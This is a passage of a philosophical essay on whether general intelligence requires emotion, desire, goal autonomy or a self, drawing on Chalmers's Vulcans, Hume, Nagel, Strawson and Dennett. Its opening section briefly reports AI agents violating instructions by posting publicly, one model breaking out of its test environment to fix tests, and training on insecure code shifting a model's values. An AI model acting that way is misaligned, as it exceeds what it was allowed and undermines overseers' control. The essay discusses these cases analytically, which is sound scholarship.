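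Operational autonomy and problem-solving ability have clearly increased together in these models. The measurements can't show that one requires the other, because doing well on a long task requires a model to carry out many steps without help. A predictor with just as much knowledge that only answered questions would score badly.

Some agents have also done things they were not allowed to do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed for long tasks violated its instructions by posting publicly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that an earlier OpenAI model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model fixed the tests to finish its assigned job, which took initiative but not a new final goal. In other incidents, including the attack on Hugging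 Face, agents may also have broken rules while pursuing the goals they were given.

The supplement argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, even if the developers would prefer docile tools. It also points out that companies are trying to build agents because customers want them. This weakens the evidence for the first claim, because if companies train the same models to be more capable and more autonomous, the two would increase together whether or not capability produces autonomy.

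Bengio and colleagues argue that a language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed. Companies usually add goals afterwards, by training the model to follow instructions and rewarding it for answers people prefer. This suggests that much of a model's goal-directedness comes from the later training. The separation between prediction and goals isn't perfect, since a model that has learned to continue human writing can also imitate the goals of the people who wrote it.

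There is a strong case that operational autonomy is useful, because an agent can run a program, see it fail and try something else without waiting for someone to report the failure. But this doesn't make autonomy necessary for general intelligence, since a person could run the program for a system without autonomy and describe the result. That system would be slower and would depend on the person to notice what mattered, much as patients with auto-activation deficit depend on someone to prompt them.

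### Whether models have goals of their own

In their book *The Emergent Mind*, Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland write that today's AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own", as Science and Culture quotes them. They say the goals behind a model's behaviour come largely from its designers, who choose the training data and rewards. People, by contrast, have brain systems that let a goal shape their planning and reasoning, sometimes for a decade or more. Suri thinks engineers could one day build such systems into AI.

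As with a robot's set points, a goal's outside origin can't be the whole difference. How long the goal lasts may matter more. Suri notes that a chatbot keeps no record of what someone told it after a conversation ends, unless additional software stores the text. An ordinary chatbot that adopted an aim during one conversation would therefore have lost it by the next. A woman who decides at twenty to become a judge can organise the next fifteen years around that goal.

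In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and his colleagues found something more like stable preferences in language models. They asked the models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the choices fitted a single ranking. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking. Larger and more capable models were more consistent, which they took as a sign that value systems emerge as models grow.

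Other researchers dispute such measurements. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models expressed could change considerably with the format of the question. Forcing a model to choose between two options also hides indifference, because a model with no preference must still pick one.

Even a perfectly consistent ranking would not show that a model had a goal, because the model could have learned which outcomes people usually prefer and be reproducing their ranking. Larger models learn such patterns better. The test for a goal is whether a preference guides the model's actions when nobody has asked about it. Consistent preferences would not amount to goal autonomy either, since a paperclip maximiser has them but never revises its goal.

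### Revising a final goal

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks a general intelligence could revise its final goal. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he disputes Bostrom's argument that a rational agent would protect its final goal from change. Bostrom assumes that what an agent wants is separate from what it believes, but Totschnig claims that goals depend in two ways on an agent's understanding of the world.

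First, the agent has to work out what its goal means. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has used up all the paper and all the people who might use paperclips. It is unclear whether the bent wires it keeps making are still paperclips. If the machine decided they were not, it would have a reason to stop before reaching that point. More precise instructions would not remove the problem, since they rely on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone told today to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought was released by burning, would have to decide what the instruction could now mean.

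Totschnig counts an agent's reinterpretation of its goal as full autonomy, because the agent determines what the goal will be. That seems too generous. A gardener told to keep the roses healthy may stop watering them every day once she learns about root rot. She has changed her methods and her idea of health, but she is still doing what her employer asked. But Totschnig is right that designers may be unable to predict how a machine will interpret its instructions.

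Second, Totschnig argues that the agent could come to see its goal as invalid, because a general intelligence would understand that a goal needs support from some value or principle and would ask what supports its own. He considers four possible sources of values: the objective world, reason, evolution and an individual's own will. He expects the agent to change its original goal in each case.

Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon applies here too, because a machine can reject a goal only by a standard it already accepts. If it gives up making paperclips because they don't promote knowledge, it already valued knowledge, and paperclips were never its final goal. It could also understand a value without adopting it, as Dung argued about ethics. A related complaint in The Ethics Blog (2022) is that Totschnig still projects our human images of ourselves onto AI.

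The reply works against the claim that a machine would change its goals by a reasoned decision, but goals can also change as a side effect of learning. Training on insecure code altered GPT-4o's answers about how AI should treat humans, although the model had not weighed its old values against a higher standard. The final goals of a machine that kept learning while it worked might change in the same way. The machine would not have governed itself, so this would not be the autonomy Totschnig has in mind.

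Language models suggest that broad knowledge and considerable problem-solving ability don't require goal autonomy. They know a great deal about ethics, including all four accounts of where values come from, yet Suri and McClelland still attribute the models' goals largely to their designers. But the models are a limited test of Totschnig's argument, because his prediction is about a machine whose understanding develops over time. A model that forgets each conversation has little opportunity to develop in that way, and one that kept learning for years might behave differently.

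## Imagining a mind without emotion, desire or self

No known patient has lost all emotion and kept high intelligence, and researchers disagree about whether language models want anything. Philosophers avoid this uncertainty by testing for conceptual separability. They describe an imaginary mind that completely lacks one trait and look for a contradiction, but contradictions are easy to miss.

### When a description is coherent

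A description can seem coherent at first and turn out to be contradictory after a little reasoning. For example, most people can picture a village barber who is one of the men of the village and who shaves all the men there who don't shave themselves, and no other men. But this description implies that he shaves himself if and only if he doesn't, so no such barber could exist. The best evidence that something is possible is therefore a description that would remain coherent after any amount of reasoning.

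Failing to find a contradiction in an idea is also weaker than conceiving of it. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, nobody could rule out a counterexample, though there could never have been one. Someone who pictured a mathematician announcing a counterexample would have imagined only the announcement, which could be mistaken. Picturing an emotionless genius from a film has the same weakness, because an actor who solves every problem in a flat voice shows only what people would take for intelligence without emotion. To conceive of the real thing, a viewer would have to work out how the character chooses a problem and when he gives up, without relying on a hidden emotion.

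Some philosophers hold that any description that passes such tests describes a real possibility. Saul Kripke's work on names and natural substances makes this harder to defend. Nobody could have known without investigation that water is H₂O, so the idea that it is something else seems coherent. Yet Kripke argued that water could not have been anything else, and that someone who seems to imagine water with a different chemistry is imagining another liquid that looks and tastes the same. A defender of Mitchell could similarly argue that perhaps intelligence is by nature a process that includes emotion, and an emotionless version would only resemble it.

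This works if "intelligence" refers to a hidden nature, as "water" refers to H2O. But if general intelligence is an ability, anything with that ability is generally intelligent, regardless of its internal workings.

A description can also be coherent when the laws of physics rule out what it describes, such as an object that travels at three times the speed of light.

### Vulcans

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines conscious beings who perceive, think and act but never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He calls them philosophical Vulcans, after the aliens in *Star Trek*, though the aliens have emotions that they have learned to control and can presumably feel pain. A philosophical Vulcan would never eat something because she enjoyed it, or show anger or joy. She might still spend her life on science because she judged it important.

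As far as Chalmers knows, no human being lacks both pleasant and unpleasant feelings, but some people come close to lacking one or the other. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who cannot feel physical pain, also has little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, though she has plenty of pleasant experiences. People with anhedonia, a symptom of major depression, feel much less pleasure than others. Such cases make it easier to believe that a mind could lack either kind of feeling. They don't show that it could lack both at once, because a mind might be able to lack one kind only if it has the other.

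One objection to the possibility of Vulcans is that every conscious state is at least slightly pleasant or unpleasant. Chalmers replies that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral, and that standard scientific models of feeling include a neutral point between positive and negative. This answers the objection well, but a neutral moment in the life of someone who can feel is different from a whole life without that capacity. Colombetti, who thinks that a basic lack of indifference underlies all experience, could say that looking at a grey wall feels neutral only to a creature who cares about other things. To show that Vulcans are contradictory, however, she would have to derive this lack of indifference from the concept of experience itself, not only from what living things are like.

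Kant raised a different doubt in his lectures on metaphysics. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Kant imagines rational beings who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. However much they knew, he says, none of it would move them, and "everything would be the same to them". If he was right, Vulcans would have no reason to do science or anything else.

Chalmers answers that people do many dull things that bring them no pleasure. He also cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguishes "wanting", which is motivation, from "liking", which is pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine would not seek food but still showed the usual signs of enjoyment, such as licking their lips, when given sugar. In other experiments, electrically stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat more, but they showed no sign of liking the food more. This second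 result is closer to the case of Vulcans, who want things without enjoying them. But those rats could still enjoy food, so the experiments show that wanting can increase without liking, but not that an animal that had never liked anything could want things.

A Vulcan must also get her values from somewhere. Chalmers compares judgements of value to judgements in mathematics, where reasoning has to start from something that seems true without further support. A Vulcan might find it self-evident that knowledge is worth having. Or she might have learned this from people who enjoyed knowledge, much as someone blind from birth learns from others that red is close to orange. Her values would then have originated in other people's feelings, but the idea of a Vulcan would still not be contradictory.

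Chalmers uses Vulcans mainly to ask who matters morally. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. To support this, he considers a person whose joys and sorrows are extremely faint. If her life matters about as much as anyone's, it would be odd if the tiny step from faint feelings to none made a life matter far less. If her life matters much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range would matter less than others, which he finds unacceptable.

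The philosopher Luke Roelofs defends a view between Chalmers's and the claim that only pleasure and suffering give a being moral status. As Chalmers describes it, Roelofs suggests that a being has moral status if some of its conscious states motivate it. These states could include feelings or a belief that something is worth doing, so Vulcans would qualify. On this view, an outcome can matter to someone who will feel nothing when it happens. A Vulcan whose life's work was destroyed would have lost something she cared about, at least in the sense that she valued it and organised her life around it. Critics who define caring as a feeling will say she merely had a goal.

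The absence of felt emotion is therefore hard to picture, but nobody has shown it to be contradictory. Vulcans may still have functional emotions. If a Vulcan is doing her accounts and hears a branch crack, she needs some process that interrupts her, as Simon argued, but nothing in her description requires that process to feel good or bad. A mind that also lacked functional emotions would be harder to sustain in a dangerous world, but it involves no contradiction.

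### One act, two explanations

Desire is harder to remove, because a mind without desires arguably could not have beliefs either. Interpretationists hold that having beliefs and desires means being a creature whose behaviour makes sense when someone attributes them to it. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett developed different versions of this idea. Lewis, for example, imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means by his words.

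Suppose a woman leaves home without her umbrella. She may dislike getting wet and expect a dry day, or she may love walking in the rain and expect a downpour. These are opposite beliefs and opposite desires, but they lead to the same act. With invented numbers, let *p* be the probability she gives to rain, *w* the value she places on getting wet, and −1 the nuisance of carrying and using the umbrella, which would keep her completely dry. She leaves it at home if

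p × w > −1

| What she wants and expects | p | w | p × w | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes rain, expects none | 0.05 | −10 | −0.5 | Leaves it |
| Loves rain, expects a downpour | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | Leaves it |
| Dislikes rain, expects a downpour | 0.9 | −10 | −9 | Takes it |

A woman who expects rain may take her umbrella or leave it, depending on what she wants, so a neighbour can't predict what she will do from her expectation alone. If she also brought in her washing, that would suggest she expected rain, but only if she wanted the washing dry. Each new act helps to narrow down her beliefs and desires together. Davidson added that interpreters must assume the other person is mostly rational and mostly right, because otherwise some combination of strange beliefs and desires would fit any behaviour.

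If interpretationism is true, the idea of a mind with beliefs but no desires is contradictory, because nothing would determine what it believed. This may seem to exclude Bengio's Scientist AI, which is supposed to understand the world and want nothing. When it gives the new fish in the pond a 70% chance of survival, people take that number as its opinion. But a machine that calculated a 30% chance and always subtracted its result from 100% before reporting it would give the same answer. To treat the answer as a belief, an interpreter has to assume that the machine aims to answer accurately.

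Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs and desires to a chess computer because assuming that it wants to win is the easiest way to predict its moves. The argument requires only this kind of desire, which a machine can have even if nothing matters to it.

Someone who rejects interpretationism could avoid even this. Engineers might look inside the perverse machine and find the calculation that gave 30%. On this view, a state is a belief about fish because of how it responds to evidence and what the system infers from it, whatever the system then does. Lewis's interpreter could use such facts too, since he knows everything physical about Karl. The argument is strongest when we have only behaviour to go on and weakens when we can inspect the mind's workings. It doesn't prove in either case that belief needs desire in the full human sense.

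### Hume's claim and Nagel's reply

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought reason only finds relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, but the sum itself gives him no reason to pay. Likewise, learning that a medicine cures a disease won't lead someone to use it if they don't care whether anyone recovers.

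Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions". He also held that passions do not represent the world, so they cannot be true or false or conflict with reason. In his most famous example, preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger is not contrary to reason. The paperclip maximiser is a modern version of the same idea.

Hume's passions include calm ones, such as a general concern for one's own good, which people mistake for reason because they cause so little disturbance. His argument is therefore a problem for a mind that acts without any desire, but not necessarily for a Vulcan, whose concern for science might be a calm passion.

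Thomas Nagel replied in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Some, such as hunger, simply come over a person. Others result from having a reason. For example, a woman learns that she will be working in Lisbon next year and decides to study Portuguese. She now wants to study it, but this may mean only that she has recognised a reason and is acting on it. She need not have had an earlier desire that motivated her. Nagel thought that a person's future interests can move her in this way, and that other people's interests can too.

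A follower of Hume will say that next year's conversations matter to her now because she already had a standing desire for her life to go well. Nagel would say that this desire, too, may reflect her recognition that her future is as real as her present. The dispute is partly about words. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, philosophers often use "desire" for any mental state that motivates, which makes it almost trivial that action requires one. Some also think that a single state, called a "besire", can be both a belief and a desire. The belief that science is important might be a besire if having it already meant being moved to do science.

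Nagel's reply therefore allows a mind that starts with no desires and acquires them by reasoning, but not one that acts for a reason while having no desire. The second kind of mind seems contradictory, since to act for a reason is to be disposed to bring something about.

### Whether inquiry requires wanting answers

Perhaps a mind could think without acting. Some beliefs form whether or not anyone wants them, as when a man hears rain on the roof and comes to believe that it is raining. A system could form beliefs in the same passive way from everything it receives.

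Finding something out requires choosing what to examine. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge is safe has to choose which bolts to inspect. Even reasoning from known facts involves a choice, because every fact has infinitely many consequences. For example, "it is raining" implies "it is raining or the moon is hollow", and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. A mind has to prefer conclusions that bear on a question, because if it drew valid conclusions at random, it would make no mistakes but also make no progress.

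Somebody else can supply the question, as people do for patients with auto-activation deficit. But once the mind starts working on it, something has to select steps because they lead towards an answer. That is a desire in the thin sense, or very close to one. It doesn't follow that the mind enjoys finding the answer or is bothered by failing to find it.

Chalmers considers "pure thinkers", who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics and philosophy but no senses, feelings or motivation to act on the world. He notes that they would still seem to want to think about mathematics. He is unsure whether a more extreme thinker could have only a brute disposition to think, with no desire behind it. His doubt is reasonable. If the disposition made the thinker drop useless steps and return to promising ones, it is hard to say what a desire for the answer would add, apart from a feeling. If it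 did not, the thinker might have a stream of thoughts but would hardly be solving problems.

So we can imagine without difficulty a mind that stores information and wants nothing. A mind that answers a question without caring about it may be hard to picture, but the idea is coherent. However, a mind cannot pursue a question without being disposed to answer it, because that would be a contradiction.

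### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers thought experiment tests whether a creature can have desires without any disposition to act on them. The Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who care passionately about the local weather. They hope for sunshine and are disappointed when clouds arrive, but they cannot do anything about the weather. They cannot move and are not even disposed to try.

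The story is a counterexample to the common action-based theories of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theories treat John's desire for Janet to love him as a disposition to do whatever he believes would make her love him. If Weather Watchers can long for sunshine, at least one kind of desire involves no such disposition. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds against the action-based view, but he finds little argument for Strawson's own proposal that desire is essentially connected with pleasure and displeasure.

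Hilary Putnam imagined Super-Spartans who are too proud ever to wince or cry out and who eventually stop mentioning pain altogether. He concluded that they could feel pain without any disposition to behave as if they did. Defenders of the action-based theory can point out that a disposition need not show itself. According to an article from the Royal Institute of Philosophy, a behaviourist can appeal to what someone would do in other circumstances. A vase packed in foam is still fragile, and a paralysed man who wants a drink would reach for it if he could.

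This defence works better for the Super-Spartans, who have muscles and hold them still, than for Strawson's Weather Watchers, who are specified as having no disposition to behave. Giving a Weather Watcher legs and a way to control them would make it a different creature, so what it would do with legs doesn't settle what it wants now. A more promising answer is to include dispositions that stay inside the mind. A Weather Watcher who wants sunshine keeps turning its attention to the horizon, imagines the clouds parting and takes the first bright patch as good news. These effects distinguish wanting sunshine from wanting snow without any outward action.

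*Thought Experiments on Desire* (2018), a blog commentary on a book by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, contrasts the Weather Watchers, who care about the weather but do not act, with Warren Quinn's Radioman. Radioman turns on every radio he finds, although he values neither doing so nor anything that comes of it. Philosophers disagree about whether he wants to turn on radios. In *Desire*, Pettit (1998) describes an account that defines desire by its role of combining with belief to produce action. On that account, Radioman wants the radios on and the Weather Watchers don't want sunshine, which is roughly the opposite of what many people would say.

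Each case keeps one half of desire, so neither is a mind without it. Chalmers also considers a more extreme Weather Watcher, which perceives the weather and thinks about it but has no feelings or motivation and never acts. It might notice that pressure was falling and know that storms usually follow. It could work out *why* they follow only if inquiry doesn't need a thin desire for answers.

It is easy to accept that a mind could be intelligent without acting outwardly. People with locked-in syndrome are almost completely paralysed but can think clearly, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking one eye. But Bauby had been able to move for four decades before his stroke. A Weather Watcher would have had to learn everything by watching and, unlike Gwern's botanist, could never choose the next experiment. Such an intelligence is coherent, but it is difficult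 to explain how it would have learned.

### Thought without a thinker

Descartes thought he could be certain of his own existence because he was thinking. In the eighteenth century the physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg objected that Descartes could be sure only that thinking was going on. Lichtenberg suggested saying "it thinks", as German speakers say "it is lightning" without meaning that somebody is doing it.

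Kant's position is more demanding. He wrote in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that the "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations, because a thought that nobody could recognise as their own would be nothing to anyone. He also observed that if several beings each thought one word of a verse, none of them would be thinking the whole verse. Reasoning needs the same unity, since premises have to be brought together before anyone can draw a conclusion from them. If one person believes only that the museum closes on Mondays, and another believes only that today is Monday, neither can conclude that the museum is closed.

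This shows that reasoning requires something to hold the premises together, but not that this thing is a soul or a lasting person. Kant himself insisted on this, comparing a mind to a row of elastic balls in which each ball passes its motion to the next. One substance might likewise pass all its thoughts to another, and the last in the series would seem to remember everything, although it had only just received those thoughts. A computer that stops halfway through a proof and sends its notes to a second computer does something similar.

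In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that a person's existence consists in a brain, a body and a series of connected mental and physical events, all of which could be described completely without claiming that they belong to a person. Bernard Williams had objected to Lichtenberg that thoughts still need to be grouped somehow. If it is thought that the museum closes on Mondays, and it is thought that today is Monday, it doesn't follow that the same person has thought both. Parfit agreed, but suggested that thoughts can be grouped by the particular life in which they occur, since a life is a series of events and doesn't need an owner.

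Both sides accept that thoughts must be connected. This connection is part of a minimal self, but selfhood also involves representing oneself as one continuing subject. The philosopher John Perry gave an example of why an agent needs to do this. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was following himself. He had known that some shopper was making a mess, but only the thought "*I* am making a mess" led him to stop and fix the bag.

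An agent that moves around in the world without any way to represent itself would often make Perry's mistake of not realizing that he was the shopper with the leaking bag. A system that only answers questions might never need to represent itself, because it could know which shopper had the leaking bag and would have no bag of its own to check. Humans find such a mind hard to picture because they always imagine it from a point of view, with themselves at the center, but that doesn't make the description incoherent. Reasoning with no unity at all, however, is contradictory, because drawing a conclusion requires considering the premises together. A mind can reason without a narrative self, as K.C. did when he could not remember the events of his life.

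### Removing health and keeping the organs

In all these thought experiments, we remove a trait and assume that the rest stays the same. Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, warns that people are bad at this. He discusses philosophical zombies, beings that behave exactly like conscious people but experience nothing. Dennett thinks that the many philosophers who find zombies easy to conceive of have imagined something else without noticing.

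Dennett compares consciousness to health. Health consists in the organs working properly and is not a separate part that one could take out. It would therefore be confused to claim that a body could do everything a healthy body does, including pole vaulting and swimming the English Channel, without being healthy, and then to wonder what health is for. He thinks consciousness likewise consists in a great many abilities to notice, remember, compare and report, so nobody could remove it and leave them all in place.

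Dennett says he has tested his students and found that they don't imagine zombies fully. They readily accept that zombies would pull their hands off a hot stove but wouldn't be upset by memories of the pain. Yet a zombie that behaves exactly like a person must say that it dreads the dentist, and must avoid going for the same reasons a person does. Dennett calls zombies that can reflect on their own states "zimboes". They believe they are conscious, at least in whatever sense zombies believe anything. He argues that once people picture a zimbo in full, they have no good reason to say it lacks consciousness.

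The comparison assumes that there is nothing to consciousness beyond such abilities, which Dennett's opponents deny. He concedes that he cannot prove in advance that every defence of zombies will fail. Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality*, starts from the opposite conviction, that only a being with experience can have mental properties. He admits that he is stating an intuition rather than arguing for it. He points out that a box with one round and one square hole can sort discs from squares, and that few people would call this a mental ability. But whether a machine without experience counts as having a mind does not affect which problems it can solve.

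Dennett's warning applies to some imagined emotionless minds more than others. If emotion consists in interrupting, ranking and remembering, nobody can remove it while keeping all of those functions, any more than they can remove health from a body whose organs all work. Many imaginary "emotionless" geniuses fail this test, because their writers let them drop a hopeless approach or rush to save a friend without explaining how. The warning applies less to philosophical Vulcans, because Chalmers doesn't claim that they behave just like people. They show no anger and eat nothing for pleasure, so they lose some functions along with feeling. Whether the remaining functions would be enough for general intelligence is an open question, and imagination cannot settle it because the answer depends on how much the missing functions contributed.

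### Hofstadter's question

People can also make the opposite mistake of imagining that abilities belong together when they don't. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which was built only for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Even a thoughtful observer had been wrong to tie chess to general intelligence, though Deep Blue did not test his link between general intelligence and moods.

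Hofstadter also suggested that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. Human neurons perform enormous amounts of calculation, but nobody can use them directly to total a grocery bill. A thinking machine might treat the number 2 as people do, as a concept with many associations, such as couples and the word "too". It would then add slowly and make mistakes, even though its circuits added perfectly.

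Language models partly support his view. A model with ten billion parameters does roughly twenty billion additions and multiplications to produce each token, but it cannot use those operations directly to solve a sum it is given. It has to learn arithmetic as it learns everything else. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates that the answer is around 92, another determines that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and together they give 95.

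When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. It had apparently learned this explanation from human writing, and the method it actually used from practice at predicting text. Someone imagining a thinking machine in advance would probably have assumed that it could at least report how it does a simple sum.

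The mismatch is evidence that a system can solve a problem without correctly representing how it does so. But people show similar mismatches, so this one doesn't separate intelligence from a self any more than human thinking does. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, they mentioned the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position.
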